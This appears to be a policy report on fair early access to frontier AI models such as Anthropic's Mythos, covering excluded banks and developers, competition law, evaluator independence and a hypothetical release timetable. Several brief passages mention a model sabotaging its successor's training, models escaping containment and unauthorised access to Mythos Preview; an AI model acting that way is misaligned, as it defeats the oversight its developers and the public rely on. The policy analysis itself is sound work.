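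Small banks have complained more about security than about losing business. American Banker's *Trump's AI order gives small banks access to new AI models* reported that community bankers worried about protecting themselves against Mythos while large banks got an early look at it. In April their trade association, the Independent Community Bankers of America, set up a task force and advisory group of nearly 100 bankers from 39 states. It also took community banks' concerns to Glasswing members, according to Independent Banker's *ICBA ensures community bank perspective is represented in AI security discussions*. In a June letter to the Treasury, Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that the department had "merely convened a meeting with big bank CEOs" and asked Anthropic for access to the model (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

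The bankers' association welcomed the June executive order's provisions for community banks and said it hoped for "equitable access to federal AI security resources", according to Independent Banker's *ICBA offering community bank AI perspective at Senate hearing*. It is not publicly known whether any small bank has received a frontier model as a result.

Banks with early access have complaints too. JPMorganChase was a launch partner, but its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, has likened paying AI companies for protection against AI threats to "buying a fire extinguisher from the arsonists". PYMNTS's *Banks Grow Weary Over Cost of AI-Powered Threat Protections* (2026) reported in December that banks were growing frustrated with the cost of this protection.

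### Smaller AI developers and the September letter

Twenty-eight organisations asked President Trump on 9 September to publish the government's framework for reviewing frontier models. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) has signatories from right and left, including Americans for Prosperity and Public Citizen. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology jointly led the effort.

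The groups accept that officials may have to keep parts of the framework secret for security or confidentiality, but they want to see its standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They argue that a government that gets powerful technology first, and can restrict everyone else's access to it, must let the public see how it uses that power. Congress also needs the text because it is working on its own rules.

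The letter also warns that sharing the framework only with the largest AI companies could influence the structure of the market and entrench those companies' models. It could also enable regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the officials meant to oversee it. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration had generally excluded smaller and open-source companies from its conversations.

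Secrecy could make it harder for smaller developers to plan. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, so they presumably know how long to allow for a review and what officials will ask for. A start-up finishing its first frontier model would have to guess, and might promise customers a launch date it could not keep. American Banker reported that Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics praised the June order for rejecting mandatory licensing, but warned that voluntary review could still become a gatekeeping system that favours incumbents.

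Few small developers are likely to be in this position yet, since the framework exempts open models and probably the less advanced closed ones. An exempt developer can gain if it launches while a larger rival waits for a review. If officials extended the framework to open models, it would lose that advantage and face rules that its rivals had helped to shape. The signatories are advocacy and research groups, and their letter does not name a company that the secrecy has harmed.

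The letter did not get the framework published. On 6 October, Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that Democrats were still asking for answers.

### Europe's wait for Mythos

European Commission officials were due to visit San Francisco in late May to ask Anthropic for access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Top American banks already had access. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reported that European banks were among the most alarmed by the model because they are closely connected and still rely on ageing software. Sandro Gozi, a member of the European Parliament, told the magazine that Europe "must not be excluded from access to strategic technologies" needed for cybersecurity, and that it should not depend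 on private companies or foreign decisions to understand its own weaknesses. The French developer Mistral offers an alternative, but the magazine described Europe's AI platforms as far behind American ones.

Anthropic invited the EU's cybersecurity agency to use Mythos, but the US imposed export controls before the agency gained access. The Commission responded that such measures should not discriminate against partners, according to Reuters' *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*. On 1 July, the day Fable 5 returned, the Commission said the invitation had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", as quoted in MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). Some American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 five days earlier. Anthropic said it was still working with the US government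 to extend access to its other partners at home and abroad.

The delay left the agency less time to prepare, but any competitive harm would fall on European banks, which could lose customers to American competitors after a break-in. No break-in in Europe has been publicly linked to the delay.

### Did defenders gain from the head start?

Giving a few defenders early access can be fair to those left out if it protects them too. For this to work, attackers must not have a comparable model while the defenders repair their software. The defenders must also protect many others, and access must widen before those still without it face the same attacks.

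The case for Glasswing is strong on the second point. When Microsoft repairs Windows, the patch also reaches small banks, hospitals and foreign governments that never had Mythos. Warren's letter cites an estimate that outside suppliers were responsible for 30% of data breaches across all industries in 2025, so a small bank may gain more from its software supplier's access than from its own. The first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about eight weeks. Nolan reported that Mythos Preview had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone on 7 April, criminals could have started looking for the same flaws that day. Organisations with no security staff would probably have suffered most, even with equal access.

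Anthropic also released Claude Security for defenders outside the programme. The product uses the company's best public models to scan code and suggest patches. Trusted security teams could also request the tools Anthropic had built to help its partners find flaws faster.

Someone still had to repair those flaws. Anthropic said many partners were using Mythos Preview to write patches, but its June update does not give the number of flaws they had fixed. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell how much safer the software became during the 63 days.

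The speed of repair matters because other companies may match Mythos before the partners finish. If the partners repaired 50 of the 10,000 flaws a day, they would need 200 days, slightly more than the low end of the 6 to 12 months that Anthropic expected other companies to take to catch up. But OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol only 80 days after Glasswing began, and described it as competitive with Mythos Preview on the cyber benchmark ExploitBench. By day 80, the partners would have repaired 4,000 flaws and left 6,000 open.

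OpenAI released Sol with safeguards, and in tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers it found bugs but did not build a complete working attack by itself, so its release did not give every criminal an equivalent of Mythos. The release still suggests that there was less time for repairs than Anthropic expected.

Attackers may also have had some of these abilities already. The Discord group that got into Mythos Preview had used it since the first day, though no attack is known to have resulted. Anthropic said that even the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the flaws in the Amazon report. The flaws were routine, so the test does not show that weaker models could match Mythos on harder ones. But the result does mean that defenders without Mythos could have found some of their own flaws using public models.

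Access widened quickly, but Glasswing still had only about 200 members. That was 0.1% of the 200,000 defenders who would need such capabilities, by the low end of Anthropic's estimate.

The case for a head start is strongest for companies that maintain widely used software, though it depends on how quickly they fix that software. The case is weaker for a security vendor given access before similar competitors. The vendor's customers gain protection, but a competitor might have given them the same protection, and the vendor gets a commercial advantage it did not have to earn.

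### What developers gain from scarcity

Developers profit from restricting access as well as widening it. Axios pointed out that selective access lets Anthropic and OpenAI charge for dangerous capabilities while keeping them away from attackers, at a time when both companies were considering going public.

OpenAI argued in a note to investors that Anthropic may have limited Mythos less out of caution than because it lacked computing power, PYMNTS reported. OpenAI said it had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2025, compared with an estimated 1.4 for Anthropic. Anthropic disputed the explanation, and OpenAI had an obvious reason to make a rival look short of capacity. But Anthropic could have been both worried about misuse and short of computing power, and the high price of Mythos Preview would have helped with both problems.

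Anthropic also had business ties to some of the launch partners it chose. It had recently announced a deal with two of them, Broadcom and Google, for about 3.5 gigawatts of computing capacity from 2027. Both make products that many organisations rely on, so they might well have qualified anyway. Still, a developer that selects its own partners will often be choosing among its suppliers, investors and best customers.

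### How competition law might apply

No competition authority is publicly known to have investigated Glasswing or OpenAI's Daybreak. Madhavi Singh sets out the case for concern in an article for ProMarket, published by the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. Her argument relies on Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US law against agreements that restrain trade.

Singh argues that Glasswing could amount to a concerted refusal to deal, in which companies act together to shut out others. Google can secure its browser before smaller competitors get the same chance, and CrowdStrike can use a model that smaller security firms cannot. The partners also exchange technical information and best practices. The Department of Justice has said that exchanging information can be illegal even if it does not lead to price-fixing.

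The first claim has a weakness, because US law generally lets a single company choose its customers, and Anthropic appears to have chosen the partners itself. To prove a boycott, a court would probably want evidence that partners had agreed to keep a competitor out, and no such evidence is public. Since June, a developer has also been able to reply that the government had a say in its list of partners.

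Much would depend on which legal test the court used. Some agreements, such as price-fixing and group boycotts among competitors, are illegal "per se", so courts do not consider their benefits. Under the "rule of reason", courts weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. JD Supra's *Collective Action or Collusion*, an article mainly about environmental initiatives, explains that courts use the rule of reason when a joint effort has a legitimate aim, such as product safety, and does not exclude competitors or raise prices. Glasswing has a legitimate aim but leaves some competitors without the model, so its lawyers would need good evidence that the restrictions made software safer.

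Some partners now work together on standards as well as on finding flaws. Anthropic is drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score jailbreaks on how much capability they unlock, how many tasks they work for, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how easily others could find them. The scale could help governments tell a minor fault from an emergency. It could also let large developers write a test that officials then apply to smaller ones. Singh warns that a coalition's best practices can become barriers to entry. Anthropic has invited other developers to take part, which reduces this risk.

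Companies can ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a planned collaboration. The department issued several during the COVID-19 pandemic to companies working together to supply medicines and protective equipment. Such a letter does not rule out later action. No letter about Glasswing is publicly known. The general guidance on collaborations among competitors is also unsettled. In February 2026 the department and the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on possible new guidance, according to the law-firm alert *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance* (2026).

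In the EU, a company that was refused a model could turn to Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which forbids dominant companies to abuse their position. It would first have to show that the developer was dominant, which is difficult when several companies sell leading models. Cleary Gottlieb's *EU Competition Law Newsletter Q4 2025* explains the test from the 1998 *Bronner* judgment. A refusal is abusive only if it meets three conditions:

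- The thing refused is indispensable for competing in a related market, with no actual or potential substitute.
- The refusal is likely to eliminate all competition in that market.
- The dominant company has no objective justification.

A security firm without Mythos Preview would struggle to meet any of them. Sol was a potential substitute within 80 days, other security firms continued to compete, and Anthropic could cite the danger of misuse.

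The firm might have a better chance under a 2025 judgment about Android Auto, Google's software for cars. The EU's Court of Justice held that a dominant company can abuse its position by refusing access to a platform it built for others to use, even if the platform is not indispensable. A hosted model sold to other businesses is more like such a platform than the newspaper delivery network in *Bronner*, which its owner built for its own use. But the court also accepted that protecting a platform's security can justify a refusal.

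The European Commission (2026) covers access restrictions and refusal to supply in separate chapters of its guidelines dated 3 September 2026. Its recent AI cases concern companies that control a platform and also offer their own AI services on it. Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point* describes an Article 102 investigation into Meta over WhatsApp and measures that require Google to give competing AI assistants equal access to features on Android devices. Anthropic would be in a similar position if it withheld Mythos from security firms that compete with Claude Security.

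Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy*, argues that American, European and British regulators intervene in AI markets too early, having opened investigations before anyone could identify significant harm to competition. A case against Glasswing would face the same objection until an excluded company could show what it had lost.

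## Which rules would reduce leaks and unfairness?

A company left out of an early-access programme is unlikely to get in through competition law, so fairer access depends mostly on rules that developers adopt or legislators impose. Most current proposals concern safety testers, and few deal with companies that get a model for their own use. Some rules that would make selection fairer would also make leaks more likely.

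### Published criteria and recipient lists

Publishing the criteria for trusted partners would have few drawbacks. Organisations could see whether they qualify and, if not, what they would have to change. The coalition that wrote to President Trump in September asked for the government's standards and requirements. Officials replied to such requests that the framework would change as the technology did, but they could publish each new version. An attacker would learn almost nothing from general criteria. Publication would mainly inconvenience the people selecting partners, who would have to explain why they admitted a favoured supplier that didn't meet the criteria.

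Publishing recipients' names is riskier, because a list that lets outsiders check whether the selection followed the criteria also tells attackers whom to target. Well-known testers already attract attacks. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 attackers stole a key that let them run public models at its expense. In May attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses. Nobody has shown that the attackers wanted unreleased models. Still, a small organisation with weaker security than METR's would have good reason to keep quiet about its early access.

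Delaying publication of the recipients' names removes much of this risk. British officials did not have to name the offices that had seen figures early until the figures came out, when the early knowledge was worthless. A developer could likewise name reviewers and commercial customers on the day of general release. Delay works less well for defenders, who may keep a stronger version of the model after that day. For them, the developer could publish the number of recipients in each industry and give the names to an auditor or a congressional committee.

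### Reasons, appeals and a neutral selector

Published criteria are little help to an organisation refused early access if nobody has to explain the refusal. In August, five senators asked the administration how a company could rebut or appeal a decision. The June order gives nobody an enforceable right to do either.

A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would give developers much of this protection. Politico published it on 16 October. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*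 (Hashim, 2026) adds that the court would owe no deference to the department or to outside evaluators. The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

Such a law might have prevented the June shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for which officials published no reasons. However, officials could have argued that export controls were a separate matter. The law would not help a hospital or small bank that wanted to become a trusted partner, because it protects developers.

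Would-be partners who are turned down need a fast appeal. OpenAI's partners had GPT-5.6 Sol for 13 days before the public did, so most appeals would have ended too late. Written reasons for a refusal could also reveal that a new model exists. Both problems are smaller if organisations can qualify at any time of year, before a particular model is ready. A water company turned down in March for poor security could fix the problem, appeal, and be eligible for a launch in June. The pool of approved organisations would probably grow, as the British lists did, so approval should make an organisation eligible without guaranteeing it a place in the first group.

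Someone still has to choose from the pool. A sales team has a reason to favour large customers. A developer could easily give the job to its security staff instead, but they work for the same company. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow down. If the government chose, officials could favour their political allies.

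An independent board, like the one academics proposed in 2021, would avoid both conflicts of interest. But a board that knew several developers' launch plans would be as attractive to thieves as the newswires that held hundreds of companies' results. The board could reduce this danger by ranking applicants without receiving any details of the models.

### Shorter windows and fewer early recipients

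A maximum length for early access would limit the commercial lead it gives. The June order limits the government's head start over trusted partners to 30 days, but not the partners' head start over everyone else. If a 30-day limit had applied to Project Glasswing, Anthropic would have had to either release Mythos Preview by 7 May, before it considered its safeguards ready, or cut off defenders who were still finding flaws. A limit therefore suits early access for commercial use better than early access for defence or testing.

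Long tests extend partners' commercial lead only if partners get the model at the same time as testers. Suppose both groups get it 20 working days before the planned release, and the testers then ask for 20 more. The partners' lead doubles to 40 working days. If partners instead get access ten working days before the actual release, their lead stays at ten days however long testing takes. The delay still burdens the developer, and Charnock and colleagues note that long evaluations also tie up its staff.

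Keeping the first group small reduces leaks, but it conflicts with the case for earlier testing. Apollo Research argues that some of the worst dangers arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. A model might, for example, sabotage the training of its successor. Evaluators therefore need access when the fewest people are supposed to know about the model.

The extra risk of a leak may be small. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team works in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. If each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking, as assumed earlier, six people add about 0.06 percentage points of risk. Gyges worries instead that METR has too few staff to be a serious check on Anthropic. Doubling the team would still add much less risk than admitting one large company with hundreds of users.

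It is fairest for users who are neither testing for dangers nor repairing software to get the model on the same day as everyone else. Reviewers would lose their two weeks of practice, and the first reviews would be worse. Developers would lose useful complaints from customers before launch, but could replace some of that feedback by paying testers who agree not to sell anything built with the model until its release. If developers lack the computing power to serve everyone at once, they could admit customers in random order over a few days.

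### Laws on outside evaluators

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive called on governments to legally require other frontier developers to embed outside evaluators, as Anthropic had promised to do (Amodei, 2026). The evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them.

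*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned this into an outline for legislation in November. Two of its five principles bear directly on early access: testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. The others are risk assessments, speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier as a whole. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described the reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

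A legal duty to give evaluators early access would stop a developer from shutting them all out after a bad report. The developer could still replace the evaluator that wrote the report, unless someone else chose the evaluators or the law guaranteed each one a minimum term.

Critics such as Hashim consider Anthropic's draft bill weaker than the rival FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July with bipartisan support. Both bills would require outside evaluation. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves, while the FRONTIER Act provides for standards or licensing. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that without licensing, auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price. Licensing takes time, though, and could keep new evaluators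 out of a field that already has few. But under Anthropic's draft, the department could never set standards for evaluators, even after the field had matured.

Hashim credits the draft with good provisions on company security, which could reduce leaks, and with better handling of models that escape containment. An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft as "sensible policies", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Amodei later conceded that the company could have handled the bill better, but argued that its costly safety decisions, including the delay to Mythos, outweighed its mistakes (reply reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026).

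Both bills would override state laws on frontier AI, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, so the public would know less if a federal law replaced it without a similar duty. Anthropic called its own wording on state laws "not precise enough" and has promised to rewrite it. The EU's code already calls for outside evaluation of the most advanced models, while the British institute still depends on companies to volunteer their models.

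### A right to publish

Evaluators have less reason to soften a report if they can publish whatever they find, after a review that removes only dangerous or confidential details. Anthropic moved towards this in 2026. When METR reviewed part of the company's August risk report, Anthropic could veto the review or redact any of it. It made no redactions, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic gave up the veto under terms announced in October. Those terms still let Anthropic require some redactions.

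The first major report after that announcement was much more heavily redacted. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much faster the company's models are improving. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted information, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

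The difference in access probably explains the contrast, because evaluators who see more secrets have more that the company will want removed. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report. For the later assessment, METR's staff spent over eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and saw data on computing power and staff numbers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

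METR could still disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that other researchers need the evidence as well as the conclusions. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so they need the evidence to work out what a sound safety standard would be. A law could allow redactions only for security, and not to protect a company's commercial lead. Anthropic could answer that releasing commercially sensitive information would speed up a dangerous race, and a developer that expected to lose arguments over redactions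 might show evaluators less. An independent referee could settle disputes over particular passages, but this would give one more organisation access to the secrets.

### Funding that the developer does not control

Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators, provided the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results". That would prevent a bonus for a favourable report, but the developer could still hire someone else after a harsh one. An evaluator paid $500,000 every quarter would earn $10 million over five years. If a harsh report raised the chance of losing that contract by 20 percentage points, it would cost the evaluator $2 million on average, even though no payment depended on a result.

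The draft also falls short of Anthropic's own principles. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) requires independence and says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no fee, but it does use the company's free tokens, equipment and desks.

A levy would remove the developer's control without making evaluators rely on donations. Each frontier developer would pay into a common fund, and an independent body would assign evaluators and pay them from it. Developers could no longer choose an evaluator they trusted with their secrets, so they would need a right to object to an assignment on security grounds, with written reasons. The fund's managers would also become powerful because every evaluator would depend on them.

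### Trading bans and insider lists

Recipients could agree not to trade shares or bet on launches using what they learn about a model. The developer would keep an insider list of who learned what and when, as EU companies do. These rules would deter profiteering and help investigators trace leaks, but they would not stop someone who leaks for attention or out of anger, as the artists with access to Sora did.

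Large banks already separate their traders from staff with inside information. Smaller organisations would need a simple rule, such as a ban on trading shares in the developer, its main suppliers and companies in industries the model is likely to affect, with an exception for broad investment funds. The ban should end when the relevant facts become public. A finding that the developer has redacted may stay valuable for months, so an evaluator who knows it might have to wait longer to trade than a customer who tried the same model.

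An insider list should stay confidential, even if the developer publishes a list of organisations, because it names individuals and would be very useful to an attacker. Anthropic has filed for a share listing, according to Mowshowitz. Once its shares trade publicly, the American rules on selective disclosure would also apply to it, but they would still allow early access under a confidentiality agreement.

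### A timetable for an imagined release

The table applies these rules together to a hypothetical model with strong cyber capabilities. Days are working days before release and calendar days after it. In this example, the criteria for every tier are already public, and an independent board has approved a pool of defenders.

| Day | Who enters | Terms | What the developer or evaluators publish |
|---|---|---|---|
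| −40 | Three outside evaluators | Version without refusals, raw reasoning and internal test results; guaranteed access to the next model; trading ban | Nothing |
| −30 | Two safety institutes | Same access, for testing only; trading ban | Nothing |
| −15 | Nobody new | Developer stops changing the model; testers check the finished safeguards | Nothing |
| −10 | 20 defenders chosen by the board | Full cyber capabilities, for finding and repairing flaws only; trading ban | Nothing |
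| −5 | Nobody new | Evaluators submit reports; developer may request redactions, with reasons | Nothing |
| 0 | The public, customers and reviewers together | Version with full safeguards | Evaluators' reports, a description of every redaction, and the number of recipients and length of access in each tier |
| +30 | More defenders from the approved pool | Full cyber capabilities, for repairs only | Names of organisations that no longer need secrecy, numbers of refusals and appeals, known leaks, and the share of flaws repaired |

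The evaluators have 35 working days before they submit their reports, more than the 20 in the EU's code, and they spend ten of those days with the finished model. The institutes start 28 calendar days before the defenders, which fits within the 30 days in the June order. Defenders get only two weeks before release, but they keep their advantage afterwards because the public version blocks the most dangerous requests. If testers find that the safeguards don't hold, the developer must postpone the release. The defenders could continue repairs during the delay, but the board would suspend any security vendor that would gain a longer lead over its competitors.

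If each recipient has a 0.5% chance of leaking in each month of access (20 working days), the chance of at least one leak before release is about 9%. The evaluators have 6 recipient-months of access, the institutes 3 and the defenders 10, which makes 19 in total, and 1 − 0.995<sup>19</sup> is about 0.09.

| Plan | Recipient-months | Chance of a leak before release |
|---|---|---|
| Timetable above | 19 | 9% |
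| Same, with 20 more working days of testing | 24 | 11% |
| All 25 recipients start on day −40 | 50 | 22% |
| Timetable above, but with 200 defenders | 109 | 42% |

On these assumptions, four more weeks of testing would add little risk of a leak and would not lengthen the defenders' lead. Admitting ten times as many defenders would be far riskier, so most of the pool waits until after release. But approved hospitals and banks would then go without the model's full cyber capabilities for about six weeks after the first defenders got them, and would have to rely on their software suppliers' repairs in the meantime.
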